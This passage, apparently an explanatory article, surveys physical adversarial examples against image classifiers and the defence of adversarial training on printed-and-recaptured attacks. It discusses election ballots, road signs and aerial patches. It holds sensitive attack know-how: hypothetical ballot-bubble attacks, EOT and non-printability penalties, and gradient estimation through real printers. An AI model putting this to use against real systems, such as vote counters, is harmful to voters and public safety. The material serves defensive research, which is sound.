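# Adversarial training with print-and-scan augmentation as a defence against physical adversarial examples

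## What is a physical adversarial example, and what is this defence meant to do?

A physical adversarial example is a print or other object that someone has altered so that an image classifier mislabels it when it is photographed or scanned, although a person would still recognise it correctly. Researchers have made them from photographs, road signs, spectacle frames and ballot papers. Adversarial training with print-and-scan augmentation is a proposed defence. The developer of a classifier generates attacks against it, prints them and recaptures the prints with a camera or scanner (or simulates these steps), then trains the classifier to label the resulting images correctly.

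Many researchers have trained classifiers on digital attacks, and many have printed attacks to see whether they still work, but few have combined the two. *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 100 studies, describes five defences that use adversarial training. As described there, none of the five trains an image classifier on attacks that have passed through a printer and a camera.

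### Classifiers, perturbations and budgets

An image classifier is a function from pixels to labels. To the classifier, a greyscale image of 40 by 50 pixels is a list of 2,000 numbers, each between 0 and 1 (or between 0 and 255, the scale that image files use). The classifier computes a score for every possible label and outputs the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the classifier's weights, its internal numbers, until the correct labels get the highest scores on a large set of labelled images.

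An attacker starts from an image x that the classifier labels correctly and adds a perturbation δ, a list of changes with one entry per pixel, so that x + δ gets a wrong label. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's design and weights, so they can calculate for each pixel whether a slightly higher or lower value would increase the model's error. This targeting distinguishes a perturbation from ordinary noise. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) point out in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* that classifiers mislabel adversarial images far more often than images with random noise, even when the noise is much larger.

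Some limit on δ is necessary, since otherwise the attacker could swap the picture for a different one. That limit is the budget, ε. Its meaning depends on how one measures the size of δ, and four measures, called norms, are common. Take a strip of four pixels on the 0-to-255 scale and the perturbation δ = (3, 0, −4, 0):

| Norm | What it measures | Size of this δ |
|---|---|---|
| l∞ | The largest change to any one pixel | 4 |
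| l2 | The square root of the summed squares of the changes | √(9 + 16) = 5 |
| l1 | The sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 3 + 4 = 7 |
| l0 | The number of pixels changed | 2 |

An l∞ budget allows a small change to every pixel, while an l0 budget allows changes of any size to a few pixels. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, caution that no such measure matches human perception perfectly, so a researcher who wants a perturbation to be invisible has to ask people whether they can see it.

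For *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), Kamal, Eada and colleagues showed six US election-security experts printed attacks on ballot bubbles, the small ovals that voters fill in. The panel's majority decided which changes were too faint to notice. With pixel values on a 0-to-1 scale, the resulting budgets were 16/255 for l∞, 2 for l2, 20 for l1 and a single pixel for l0. Each bubble image has 2,000 pixels, so the l1 budget allows an attacker to turn 20 white pixels black or to shift every pixel by 1% of the range. The l∞ budget allows a shift of about 6% in every pixel, which would give an l1 size of about 125, six times the l1 limit. The budgets therefore cover different sets of attacks, and a classifier that withstands one set may fail against another.

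### Two kinds of printed attack

One kind of printed attack is a faint change over the whole image, within a small ε. The other is an adversarial patch, a small printed region such as a sticker, whose pixels the attacker may change without limit. The attacker needs different opportunities to carry out each one.

A faint attack requires control over how the entire image is produced, which makes documents a natural target. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, consider an intruder at a firm that prints ballots. The intruder adds a faint pattern to an empty bubble. Voters see a blank bubble, but the classifier in the counting machine labels it as filled. White-box knowledge is a fair assumption because US voting-system guidelines require manufacturers to publish how their machines classify a bubble. The threat is still hypothetical because the team attacked common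 research models, not the software of any real counting machine.

A faint perturbation can fool a classifier even when it is printed and photographed with ordinary office equipment. Xu, Szyller and colleagues (2024), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, printed six photographs on a colour laser printer, took pictures of the page with a phone, and fed the cropped results to ResNet-50, a standard classifier. It labelled five of the six correctly before the attack and none after a perturbation of at most 4/255 per pixel. Six images are very few, and the attackers printed and photographed the page again after each small adjustment, using the classifier's response to guide the next one, which an intruder might not be able to do.

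Patches require less from the attacker. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, printed a sticker and laid it on a table next to a banana. Without the sticker, the classifier labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence; with it, the classifier output "toaster" with 99%. The patch's design does not depend on the scene, so one person can compute it and share the file for anyone to print. Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, needed only a colour printer and a camera, plus white-box knowledge of the classifier, to make stickers resembling abstract art. The stickers made the classifier label a Stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in every condition tested.

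The same team also made full-size paper posters of road signs with subtle changes across the sign's face, which shows that subtle attacks can work outdoors too. But they had to confine the changes to the sign, because a poster can't change the trees and sky behind it.

An attack can succeed even when it is visible. Brown and colleagues observe that many classifiers run with no person checking each input, and a passer-by who notices a patch may take it for art. They conclude that defending only against small perturbations is not enough. This matters for any defence that relies on training, because a classifier trained on faint changes within some ε has not been trained on anything like a bright sticker.

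In both kinds of attack, the attacker usually controls only the print, and someone else owns the camera or scanner. On a road, the distance, angle and light keep changing, and dirt may cover the sign or the lens. *AdvScene* (2026) calls this variation, along with printing artefacts and sensor noise, a central challenge for physical attacks. Ballots are scanned under steadier conditions, but the attacker has no further access to a ballot once officials have distributed it.

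Optimised adversarial prints are still mostly confined to laboratories. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes several real attempts to get past image-based systems, and the methods were crude. Attackers used masks, wigs and deepfakes against a face-recognition service, and cropping and blurring against a detector of fraudulent web pages.

### Training on attacks as they look after recapture

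The defence combines two older techniques, data augmentation and adversarial training. Data augmentation adds altered copies of the training images (rotated, darkened, blurred) under their original labels, so that these differences stop affecting the classifier's output. The developer picks alterations that are likely to occur in use, without regard to the classifier's particular weaknesses. In print-and-scan augmentation, the copies are printed and recaptured, or altered to simulate this process.

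Adversarial training, by contrast, searches for the classifier's weaknesses. At each step the developer attacks the current classifier using a batch of training images, then adjusts the weights so that the attacked images get their correct labels. The adjustment changes which perturbations work, so the next step needs new attacks. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave the method its modern form, in which the attack maximises the model's error within a fixed set of allowed perturbations and the training minimises that worst-case error.

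Stronger attacks have broken most proposed defences, but NIST counts adversarial training among three classes that have proved resilient. It also notes that adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unattacked images and always requires more computation. The protection is incomplete. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, Mądry and colleagues' classifier labelled 46% of images correctly under a strong white-box attack. Mahmood and colleagues cite about 71% for a much later defence. Both figures are for digital attacks, which involve no printing.

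Combining adversarial training with print-and-scan augmentation is meant to train a classifier on the images it would actually receive from an attacker once deployed. Training only on ordinary prints leaves out attacks, while training only on digital attacks leaves out the changes that ink, paper and a lens make to them. Experiments are needed to show whether training on recaptured attacks beats digital adversarial training by enough to justify the extra work.

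### Clean accuracy and robust accuracy

Clean accuracy is the share of unattacked images that a classifier labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. Suppose an undefended classifier labels 190 of 200 test images correctly, but only 60 after an attack. Its clean accuracy is 95% and its robust accuracy is 30%. After adversarial training, the counts might be 180 and 130, or 90% and 65%. The classifier then labels 70 more attacked images correctly, but 10 fewer unattacked ones. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how often attacks occur.

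Both numbers are hard to interpret without knowing whether the images were digital originals or recaptures. Kamal and colleagues chose 1,000 bubble images that their classifiers labelled correctly in digital form, then printed and scanned them without any attack. The largest of their four classifiers, CaiT, labelled 96.9% of the scans correctly. A separate network that removes printing noise raised this to 99.4%.

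Robust accuracy can also hide the fact that a classifier's errors all fall in one class. Half of the images in those tests were empty bubbles and half were filled, and the classifiers commonly mislabelled every attacked empty bubble while labelling every attacked filled one correctly. This gives a robust accuracy of 50%, the same as random guessing would, even though an attacker who wants to turn blanks into votes succeeds on every empty bubble.

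The robustness a system needs depends on its use. Mahmood and colleagues consider a two-candidate race with a two-point margin, in which 12% of voters leave the contest blank. Suppose that every ballot carries the attack, that it works on one bubble in ten, and that 30% of voters whose ballots are then flagged as double-marked submit them anyway. A trailing candidate on 43% gains 1.2 points from blank ballots, while a leader on 45% loses about 1.35 points to spoiled ones. This reverses the result even though robust accuracy is 90%.

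### One image from file to label

Xu and colleagues write the whole system as f(d(x + δ)). Here f is the classifier and d is the print-and-scan channel, meaning everything that happens to the image between the file sent to the printer and the file that the classifier receives. In Kamal and colleagues' experiments an attacked bubble takes this route:

1. The attacker computes δ for a digital image of an empty bubble and adds it to the file.
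2. An office laser printer puts up to 96 such bubbles on a letter-sized sheet. The perturbation now exists only as toner.
3. A document scanner turns the sheet back into a digital image.
4. Software lines the scan up with the original page layout and cuts out each bubble at its original 40 by 50 pixels.
5. The noise-removing network cleans up the cut-out image.
6. The classifier outputs "blank" or "filled".

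If a phone replaces the scanner, the third step is taking a photograph, and the fourth must also correct for perspective. Kurakin and colleagues, who ran the first systematic tests with photographed prints, put QR codes in the corners of the page for this correction.

The defence changes the weights of the classifier f in step six before any real ballot arrives. It does not change the printer, the scanner or the incoming image. During training, the developer has to repeatedly send attacked images with known labels through steps two to five, or through a simulation of them. The noise-removing network in step five is a different kind of protection because it alters the image rather than the classifier. Kamal and colleagues trained that network partly on printed and scanned images, but they did so to undo printing noise. They measured how well attacks work and did not test this defence. A developer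 who did test it would also have to deal with the attacker's choice of printer, since the d used in training may differ from the d that an attack passes through.

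## What do printing and recapture do to an attack?

Printing and recapture change the whole image, often by more than the perturbation does, so many faint attacks stop working. Some survive, and an attacker who plans for the print-and-scan channel can make survival more likely. The experiments below measure the channel and the attacks that pass through it. None of them involved training a classifier to resist printed attacks, so they indicate what the training images should look like, but not whether the training works.

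### From screen colours to ink

A screen makes colours by adding red, green and blue light, while a printer uses inks that absorb some of the light white paper would reflect. Cyan ink absorbs red, magenta absorbs green and yellow absorbs blue. Many printers also use black ink, which gives denser blacks and saves the costlier coloured inks, according to *Digital Color Imaging*, a survey of colour engineering. Before printing, software converts each pixel's red, green and blue values into amounts of ink.

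Inks cannot match the most vivid screen colours. The range of colours that a printer can reproduce on a given paper is its gamut, and printing software replaces any colour outside the gamut with one on its boundary. Two different screen colours can therefore print as the same colour, and a perturbation that only changes one into the other is lost in printing.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, measured how printing and scanning changed colours for one printer. They printed a chart of 216 colours, scanned it, and compared each scanned colour with the requested colour. The median difference was 14.4 on the CIEDE2000 scale, where a difference of about 1 is barely visible. Average chroma, a measure of colourfulness, fell from 60.1 to 32.7. Some of that error comes from the scanner, but a printed attack also has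 to pass through a scanner or camera.

### A halftone example

An ordinary laser printer has no grey toner, so it produces the appearance of grey with a pattern of tiny black dots. This technique, called halftoning, works because the eye averages over small areas. A scanner also averages, but over areas of a fixed size.

Mahmood and colleagues printed their ballots at 1200 dots per inch (dpi) and scanned them at 200 dpi, so each scanned pixel covers 6 × 6 = 36 dot positions. If n of them are black, the ideal grey level is 255 × (1 − n/36), so each black dot lowers it by 255/36, or about 7 levels. A scanned pixel can therefore take only 37 grey levels, compared with 256 in the file.

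Suppose that the printer rounds each pixel to the nearest whole number of dots, and that an attacker darkens two neighbouring greys by 4 or 8 levels:

| Original grey level | Dots before the attack | Dots after darkening by 4 | Dots after darkening by 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 8 | 8 | 9 |
| 202 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

A perturbation of 4/255 vanishes at a starting level of 200, but at 202 it adds a whole dot, which nearly doubles the perturbation's size. Across all starting levels, a change of 4 adds a dot about 56% of the time and otherwise has no effect. A change of 8 always adds at least one dot, and adds two about 13% of the time.

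Some real halftoning methods pass each pixel's rounding error on to its neighbours, so a faint change across a wide area can survive as a few extra dots even if most pixels don't change. Scan resolution also affects what survives. *Separating a Real-Life Nonlinear Image Mixture* used 100-dpi scans of 1200-dpi prints so that the dot grid would not show. At that resolution, each scanned pixel covers 144 dots, each worth less than 2 grey levels. The greys are finer than in a 200-dpi scan, but each pixel averages over four times the area, which blurs a detailed perturbation.

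### Ink spread, paper and blur

Printed dots rarely cover exactly the intended area. Ink and toner spread, and some of the light that enters the paper between dots scatters underneath them and never comes back out. Both effects darken the print. If each dot darkened one and a half times its nominal area, it would account for about 11 levels in the example above.

Printers also misprint individual dots. Gorbachev and Yakovleva (2011), in *A binary noisy channel to model errors in printing process*, treat each dot as a bit that noise can flip or erase. They found that even these simple errors visibly distort the picture, and that halftoning methods can be compared by how well they tolerate such errors. With 36 dots per pixel, one missing dot can cancel most of an 8/255 perturbation.

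The camera or scanner then adds blur and noise of its own. Ferrara, Franco and Maltoni (2019), in *Face morphing detection in the presence of printing/scanning and heterogeneous image sources*, use an earlier model that puts most of these effects into one formula:

recaptured image = K[I ∗ τ₁ + (I ∗ τ₂) · N₁] · s

Here I is the original image, and ∗ denotes filtering, which combines each pixel with its neighbours. The filter τ₁ is the combined blur of the printer and scanner. The filter τ₂ picks out edges, where the random noise N₁ is strongest. The sampling function s divides the result into pixels. K adjusts brightness, contrast and colour, and adds further noise, usually more in dark areas.

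Blurring is a weighted average, so it acts on the perturbation separately from the picture underneath. It removes fine patterns and preserves coarse ones. If a blur gives half the weight to a pixel and a quarter to the neighbour on each side, a perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 from one pixel to the next becomes ½ × 8 − ¼ × 8 − ¼ × 8 = 0. A wide band of +8 stays at +8 except near its ends.

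### From the sensor to the classifier

Several later steps also average neighbouring pixels:

- **Colour interpolation.** In the scanners that Mahmood and colleagues describe, each point on the sensor records only one of the three colours, and software estimates the other two from nearby points. Two-thirds of the colour values in the image are therefore estimates.
- **Resampling.** Software resizes the image to fit the classifier. *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025) notes that viewing distance and angle change a patch's scale as well. In Shrestha and colleagues' aerial images, a two-metre decal has 256 colour cells along each side, but one camera pixel covers about seven cells in each direction. It blends roughly 50 cells into one colour.
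- **Alignment.** The paper speeds up and slows down as it moves through a scanner, which stretches the image unevenly. Software has to undo this as it lines up the page. If the result is off by half a pixel, each new pixel is a mixture of two old ones.
- **Compression.** Formats such as JPEG save space by discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, and a faint perturbation may consist largely of such detail.

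Lighting, by contrast, brightens, darkens or tints large areas together. A scanner has its own lamp, but a camera depends on the light in the room or street. Cameras also process their images differently. *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (Woo and Lee, 2026) cites evidence that these differences can strongly affect whether a printed patch works.

### Which changes repeat?

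Developers and attackers can both reproduce the changes that printing and recapture make the same way every time, but they can only sample from the random ones.

Research on counterfeiting has measured how much printing varies. A copy detection pattern is a dense random grid of black and white cells that a manufacturer prints on packaging, and a counterfeiter's copy will contain small errors. In *Printing variability of copy detection patterns*, Chaban, Taran and colleagues (2022) printed such patterns on two industrial presses and calculated the correlation between each print and its file. Ten print runs in one session gave similar scores, but sessions held months apart differed considerably. On one press, the average correlation ranged from 0.57 to 0.63 depending on the pattern's position on the page, and the other press scored low in different positions. Turning a page upside down on the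 scanner hardly changed the scores, which suggests that the press caused these differences. The type of paper also affected the scores, and the best paper for one press was not clearly the best for the other.

Oleksiyuk, Chaban and Voloshynovskiy (2026), in *Authentication of Copy Detection Patterns via Cross-Camera Dual-Synthetic Referencing*, separated the camera's contribution from the printer's. They correlated an iPhone XS photograph of each print with several other images:

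| Image compared with the photograph | Correlation | Correlation squared |
|---|---|---|
| The original file | 0.49 | 24% |
| A neural network's prediction from the file | 0.89 | 79% |
| A prediction from the file and another phone's photograph of the same print | 0.95 | 91% |
| A second photograph with the same phone | 0.95 | 89% |

The squared correlation measures how much of the pixel variation the comparison image accounts for. The network's prediction from the file raises it from 24% to 79%, so most of the channel's effect on these patterns was predictable. Giving the network a photograph of the actual print adds another 12 percentage points, which mainly reflect how the ink happened to land on that copy. An office printer may be less consistent than the industrial press used in this test.

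The pattern of ink dots differs between printed copies but doesn't change once a copy is printed. A sticker on a road sign therefore has the same dots in every photograph, whatever the light and angle.

| Step | Mostly repeats on one device | Varies |
|---|---|---|
| Conversion to ink | The change in each colour | Slow drift as parts and inks are replaced |
| Halftoning | The dot pattern for a given file and page position | The pattern, if the layout moves |
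| Ink and paper | Average darkening, weak spots on the page | The spread of each dot, the paper's texture |
| Lighting | A scanner's lamp | Daylight, shadows, reflections |
| Lens and sensor | Colour response, blur at a fixed focus | Noise, automatic focus and exposure |
| Alignment | The correction method | The remaining error, often under a pixel |
| Interpolation, resizing, compression | The calculation | The result, because the incoming pixels differ |

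### The photographed-print experiment of 2016

Kurakin and colleagues tested what happens to attacks that make no allowance for printing. They used Inception v3, a standard classifier of everyday photographs, and compared three white-box attacks with budgets between 2 and 16 on the 0-to-255 scale:

- The one-step attack calculates only once which way to change each pixel, then moves every pixel by the full ε.
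- The basic iterative attack moves each pixel by one level, recalculates, and repeats without exceeding ε. It is an early form of projected gradient descent (PGD), now the standard attack.
- The least-likely-class attack takes the same small steps, but towards the label that had the lowest score for the original image.

The team printed original and attacked images side by side on an office printer at 600 dpi and photographed the pages with a phone. They held the phone by hand in normal indoor light and deliberately did not control the angle or distance.

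They summarised the results with the destruction rate, the share of successful digital attacks that stop working after a transformation T:

d = Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)] · C(T(X_adv)) ÷ Σ C(X) · [1 − C(X_adv)]

X is an original image and X_adv is its attacked version. C equals 1 if the classifier labels an image correctly and 0 otherwise. The denominator counts the images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it. The numerator counts how many of those it labels correctly again after the attacked versions are printed and photographed. If 60 attacks fool the classifier before printing and 15 of them fail afterwards, the destruction rate is 25%.

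Each test used 102 images. In one series the team picked them at random. In the other the team picked images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, with at least 80% confidence. The table gives destruction rates for random images first, then for selected images.

| Budget ε | One-step | Basic iterative | Least-likely class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% / 5.1% | 40.4% / 60.0% | 72.2% / 87.5% |
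| 8 | 33.3% / 14.6% | 52.1% / 64.7% | 86.3% / 88.9% |
| 4 | 46.7% / 32.4% | 52.4% / 77.5% | 90.3% / 91.9% |
| 2 | 61.1% / 49.5% | 71.7% / 80.8% | 82.1% / 93.1% |

Printing reversed the ranking of the attacks. With random images and a budget of 16, the classifier's accuracy under the least-likely-class attack was 1.0% on screen and 60.0% on the photographs. Accuracy was 28.4% on screen and 49.0% on the photographs under the basic iterative attack, and 36.3% and 36.4% under the one-step attack. Kamal and colleagues also found that the most effective attacks on screen were not always the most effective on printed ballots.

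Kurakin and colleagues think iterative attacks survive printing and recapture less often because they rely on subtler patterns. Each small step adjusts the pixels in relation to one another, and blur or noise disrupts that adjustment. The one-step attack is cruder, but it changes every pixel by the maximum amount. The selected images support this explanation. Iterative attacks chosen for producing very confident errors on screen were more likely to fail on paper than unselected ones, while one-step attacks chosen the same way were less likely to fail.

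Even at ε = 2, between a third and a half of the one-step attacks survived. This is possible because a classifier combines the values of many thousands of pixels, so a change that survives in only some of them can still add up.

The destruction rate somewhat overstates how well perturbations survive. In the selected series with one-step attacks at ε = 16, the classifier also mislabelled 18% of the photographs of unattacked images, though it had labelled all of those images correctly on screen. Some of the surviving attacks may therefore have succeeded because of the printer or camera. The samples are also small, and the 12.5% figure for random images comes from only about 50 successful attacks.

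To find out which parts of printing and recapture disrupt attacks, the team applied digital distortions one at a time to 1,000 images attacked at ε = 16. Changes in brightness and contrast destroyed under 5% of the one-step and basic iterative attacks, and under 20% of the least-likely-class attacks. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed many more, up to 80–90% of the iterative attacks.

### Limiting an attack to printable colours

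Shrestha and colleagues found that whether restricting the attacker to printable colours weakens an attack depends on the system under attack. They designed patches for vehicle roofs and tested them in simulated aerial images against segmentation models, which label every pixel, and object detectors, which draw boxes around objects. The results may not carry over to classifiers of whole images.

One set of patches used colours spaced evenly across the screen's range, and the other used colours from the measured chart. The other seventeen recorded settings were the same, and the team ran each version three times. The figures below are the average share of vehicles that a system found without the patch and missed with it.

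| System | Task | Evenly spaced colours | Printable colours |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | Segmentation | 65.5% | 77.5% |
| SegFormer-B0 | Segmentation | 10.6% | 14.7% |
| SegFormer-B2 | Segmentation | 1.2% | 1.7% |
| CLIPSeg, prompt "a car" | Segmentation from a text prompt | 55.3% | 43.4% |
| FCOS | Detection | 6.6% | 5.6% |
| YOLOv8n | Detection | 6.2% | 4.4% |

Printable colours strengthened the attack on the first three systems and weakened it on the others. A second CLIPSeg prompt gave a similar drop, and on five more systems the difference was too small to distinguish from variation between runs. Part of each figure is unrelated to the attack's design, since an ordinary decal of the same size made CLIPSeg miss 33% of vehicles and FCOS 5%. DeepLabv3-R101 is also unusual because it found only 27% of the vehicles in the first place.

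The team tried to explain the result with eleven more patches aimed at SegFormer-B0. Neither the number of colours nor their vividness accounted for it. Three random palettes closely matched the printable one in number of colours, lightness and vividness, yet gave success rates from 3.5% to 13.6%. The particular hues therefore seem to matter, but nobody has established why.

Other physical limits can reduce an attack's success far more. In a separate test with a smaller patch, the team combined a restricted palette with limits on fine detail and a requirement that the patch resemble an ordinary cargo marking. Success against SegFormer-B0 fell from 4.2% to 0.1%.

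These percentages come from simulation. When the team printed the decal and photographed it on model vehicles, none of 21 attacks worked at altitudes within the simulated range. That result is compatible with a true success rate of up to 13.3%, which is above the simulated rate of 12.1%, so the test was too small to show whether printing weakened the attack.

### Why printing is not a defence in itself

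Kurakin and colleagues did not design their printed attacks to survive printing and recapture, and they describe their success rates as a lower bound on what an attacker who did so could achieve. According to *AdvScene*, patch designers now commonly prepare their attacks with expectation over transformation (EOT), which optimises a perturbation for its average effect over many random distortions, such as rotations and changes of scale or brightness. A pattern that works only at one exact alignment scores badly on that average, so the optimisation favours patterns that still work when distorted.

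Attackers can plan for the printer's colours as well. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, describe a widely used penalty, the non-printability score:

NPS = Σ (over pixels p) min (over printable colours c) ‖p − c‖²

The score adds up the squared distance from each pixel's colour in the patch to the nearest printable colour. Minimising this sum along with the attack's main objective shifts the patch's colours towards those the printer can reproduce.

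A more direct method is to measure the channel. *TRAP* (2026), which concerns patches that mislead robot-control models, reports that a patch designed purely on screen generally fails once printed. The researchers therefore printed and photographed a board of reference colours, trained a small neural network to predict the colour changes, and used its predictions to design their patch. This method accounts for changes that are the same each time. To deal with random changes, an attacker can print several copies, photograph them, and keep the ones that work.

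Printing still makes attacks harder, particularly from a distance. Shrestha and colleagues note that Woo and Lee found a large gap between the success of digital and physical attacks on aerial vehicle detection. But an operator cannot count on that gap, because an attacker can use a larger perturbation or a visible patch, and the blur and noise that weaken attacks also reduce accuracy on benign images.

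The fragility of unprepared attacks also creates a problem for training. If a developer printed and recaptured unprepared least-likely-class attacks at ε = 16, 72% of those that worked on screen would no longer fool the classifier, based on the 2016 destruction rate. Training on the recaptured images would mostly cover failed attacks and leave out the ones that a prepared attacker would print.

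## How can printing and recapture be reproduced for training?

To make training images, a developer can print images and capture them again, apply a hand-built chain of digital distortions, or use a neural network that predicts how an image will look after recapture. Real prints contain every effect of printing and recapture but take the most work. Simulations can produce as many images as the developer wants, and some can also be used to calculate which attacks will survive printing.

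That calculation needs a gradient, a list of how much the classifier's error changes when each pixel changes slightly. To design an attack that works on paper, the developer has to know how changes to the printed file affect the error on the recaptured image. The developer can work this out with calculus if every step in between is differentiable, meaning that its output changes smoothly with its input at a rate software can calculate, but nobody can calculate that rate for a real printer.

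| | Real prints | Hand-built chain | Learned network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Print, capture, align and crop | Program each distortion and vary its strength at random | Train on recaptured images, then apply to any image |
| Labour | Repeats for every new batch and device | Choosing and tuning the distortions | A few hundred prints for each printer and camera |
| Fidelity | Complete for the devices used | Limited to the effects the developer includes | Often close, but most networks omit random variation |
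| Gradients | Only by approximation | Yes, if every step is differentiable | Yes |

The experiments below address only one part of the defence, how to make the training images. None of them trained a classifier to resist perturbations that had passed through a real or simulated printer.

### Printing and capturing real images

For *Printed and Scanned*, Paulo, Proença and Neves (2026) printed 5,687 passport-style portraits on glossy paper, four to a page. Most were morphs, which blend two people's faces so that both can use the same passport. The team ran the pages through two office scanners at two resolutions each, producing 22,748 images. Software then found each portrait, cropped it and corrected its rotation. A QR code beside each portrait recorded the name of the original file, so every scan kept its correct label. The team did not sharpen the scans or remove noise, because they wanted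 to preserve the effects of printing.

People may also have to check the scans for quality and artefacts, as Tapia, Busch and colleagues (2023) describe in *Simulating Print/Scan Textures for Morphing Attack Detection*. They note that each new scanner requires repeating the process image by image.

The effort can be worthwhile because digital images are a poor substitute. Paulo and colleagues tested eight morph detectors trained only on digital images. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where a detector misses morphs as often as it flags genuine portraits. The average rose from 11.0% on the digital files to 41.9% on the scans, and guessing would give 50%. Mahmood and colleagues found that ballot classifiers with over 99% accuracy on digital bubbles fell below 90% on printed and scanned ones when no network removed the printing noise.

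A developer with a task similar to morph detection might save some labour by scanning at only one resolution, since using 600 dpi instead of 300 made little difference to the morph detectors' average error. Small images also save paper. At the 96 bubbles per sheet that Kamal and colleagues used, 50,000 ballot bubbles would fit on 521 sheets. Mahmood and colleagues' printer could print these in about 12 minutes at its top speed of 42 pages a minute.

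Adversarial training makes printing and recapture much harder, because the attacks have to change as the classifier does. Printing a new attack on each of 50,000 images for each of 100 passes through the training set would take about 52,000 sheets. Printing one batch of attacks in advance takes far less printing, but those attacks target an earlier version of the classifier.

### Approximating the gradient of a real printer

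Xu and colleagues attacked a classifier through a real printer and phone by using a straight-through estimator. They calculated the classifier's error from the actual photograph, but calculated the gradient as though printing and photography had left the image unchanged:

f(d(x + δ)) = f((x + δ) + sg[d(x + δ) − (x + δ)])

As before, f is the classifier and d is the print-and-scan channel. The operation sg ("stop gradient") makes the software treat the difference between the photograph and the file as a constant. This is a reasonable approximation because brightening a pixel in the file also brightens the matching pixel in the photograph. The size of the estimated effect may be wrong, but PGD uses only its direction.

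They fooled the classifier this way on all six photographs with a budget of 4/255. Ordinary PGD with the same budget left three of them correctly classified after printing. The gradient estimate fails if the photograph is misaligned, because its pixels no longer match those in the file. Xu and colleagues suggest that imperfect cropping is one reason their printed attacks remained weaker than digital ones.

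The procedure is too slow for large-scale training. The experiment took 113 printouts and 113 handheld photographs. Each 12-step attack used 13 of each, including one for its random starting point. At that rate, the 100-pass training run above would need almost 680,000 sheets.

### Hand-built chains

In a hand-built chain, the developer programs each distortion as a separate function and applies them in roughly their physical order: colour shift, halftone, blur, perspective, lighting, sensor noise and compression. The developer randomises the strength of each distortion so that every copy is different. Most of the work is in choosing realistic strengths, and developers vary in how much they rely on measurements to do this.

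*We Can Always Catch You* (2021) describes a very simple simulation for designing printable patches. It blurs the patch slightly and subtracts 30 from every red, green and blue value on the 0-to-255 scale. Measurements showed that printed patches were darker than their files by an average of 30, but the simulation doesn't reproduce the variation around that average. Even so, a patch designed with this simulation worked after printing, while one designed without it worked only on screen.

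More elaborate chains group distortions by situation. *How Far Is Document Parsing from Solved?* (2026) presents a benchmark for document-reading software with ten capture scenarios, each with its own mix of distortions. The handheld-phone scenario weights perspective, glare and page curvature most heavily, while the flatbed scenario uses milder settings and emphasises scanner banding. The benchmark is for testing, but a developer could train with similar groups to avoid combinations that no real device would produce.

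*Augraphy*, a free software library for document images, shows how such a chain fits together. Groleau, Chee and colleagues (2022), in *Augraphy*, describe 26 effects arranged in three phases:

1. The ink phase alters the printed content, for example by spreading the ink or adding the streaks of an empty cartridge.
2. The paper phase creates a background with texture, stains or a watermark. The software then merges the ink with the paper.
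3. The post phase adds whatever happens to the finished page, such as folding, photocopying, faxing, scanning or JPEG compression.

Each effect is applied with its own probability, so one file can produce many different pages. The developers chose the default settings by looking at several thousand images, not by measuring a particular printer. The library is therefore better suited to a classifier that must handle many kinds of worn documents than to one that reads fresh ballots from a known machine.

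Groleau and colleagues used *Augraphy* to distort 6,202 clean pages and trained a network to reverse the distortions. They then tested it on sheets of paper that people had physically damaged. The restored pages averaged a structural similarity (SSIM) of 0.71 with the clean originals. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure, and equals 1 for identical images. The network visibly removed blur and stains but also thickened the text. The researchers gave no SSIM for the damaged pages before restoration, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

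Their other tests measured how difficult the distortions are. A standard text-reading program was 52% less accurate on average on 15 distorted documents, and four face detectors found between 4.5% and 60.1% of the faces in distorted photographs. These results show that the distortions are severe, but an unrealistic simulation could produce similar results.

*Augraphy* is built on NumPy, a numerical library that does not calculate gradients. A developer can train a model on its output, but optimising an attack through it would require rewriting the effects or using a straight-through estimator. Halftoning is a problem even in a differentiable framework. In the earlier example, darkening a pixel from 200 to 196 did not change its number of ink dots, so the gradient there is zero and does not show the attacker how to change the pixel.

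Replacing abrupt choices with smooth ones can solve this. Shrestha and colleagues made their whole print chain differentiable, and they also changed the penalty that keeps a patch's colours printable. The usual penalty considers only the nearest ink colour, so the gradient ignores all the others. Theirs uses a soft minimum over the distances ΔE to every ink colour:

−β log Σ exp(−ΔE/β), with β = 0.25

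If two colours are at distances of 1.0 and 1.2, the nearer gets 69% of the gradient and the other 31%. A third at a distance of 3 gets almost nothing. The optimiser can therefore move towards either of the close colours. A differentiable chain still needs realistic settings, and the printed test of these patches was inconclusive.

### Learning the channel from examples

Ferrara and colleagues used a formula whose settings have to be adjusted for every printer and scanner. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images* that the blur, colour response and noise of each device are difficult to measure for this purpose. A neural network can instead learn their combined effect from examples.

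Jan, Messou and colleagues (2019), in *Connecting the Digital and Physical World*, took this approach in D2P, short for "digital-to-physical". They printed 200 photographs on an inkjet printer, photographed the prints with an iPhone 6s, and trained a network p to turn each file x into an imitation of its photograph y. They tried two standard methods, pix2pix and CycleGAN. Both are generative adversarial networks, in which a generator makes images and a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish them from real ones. (The word "adversarial" here refers to the competition between the networks, not to attacks on a classifier.)

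The discriminator C outputs a number between 0 and 1, with higher values for images that look like real photographs of prints. Both methods use this loss:

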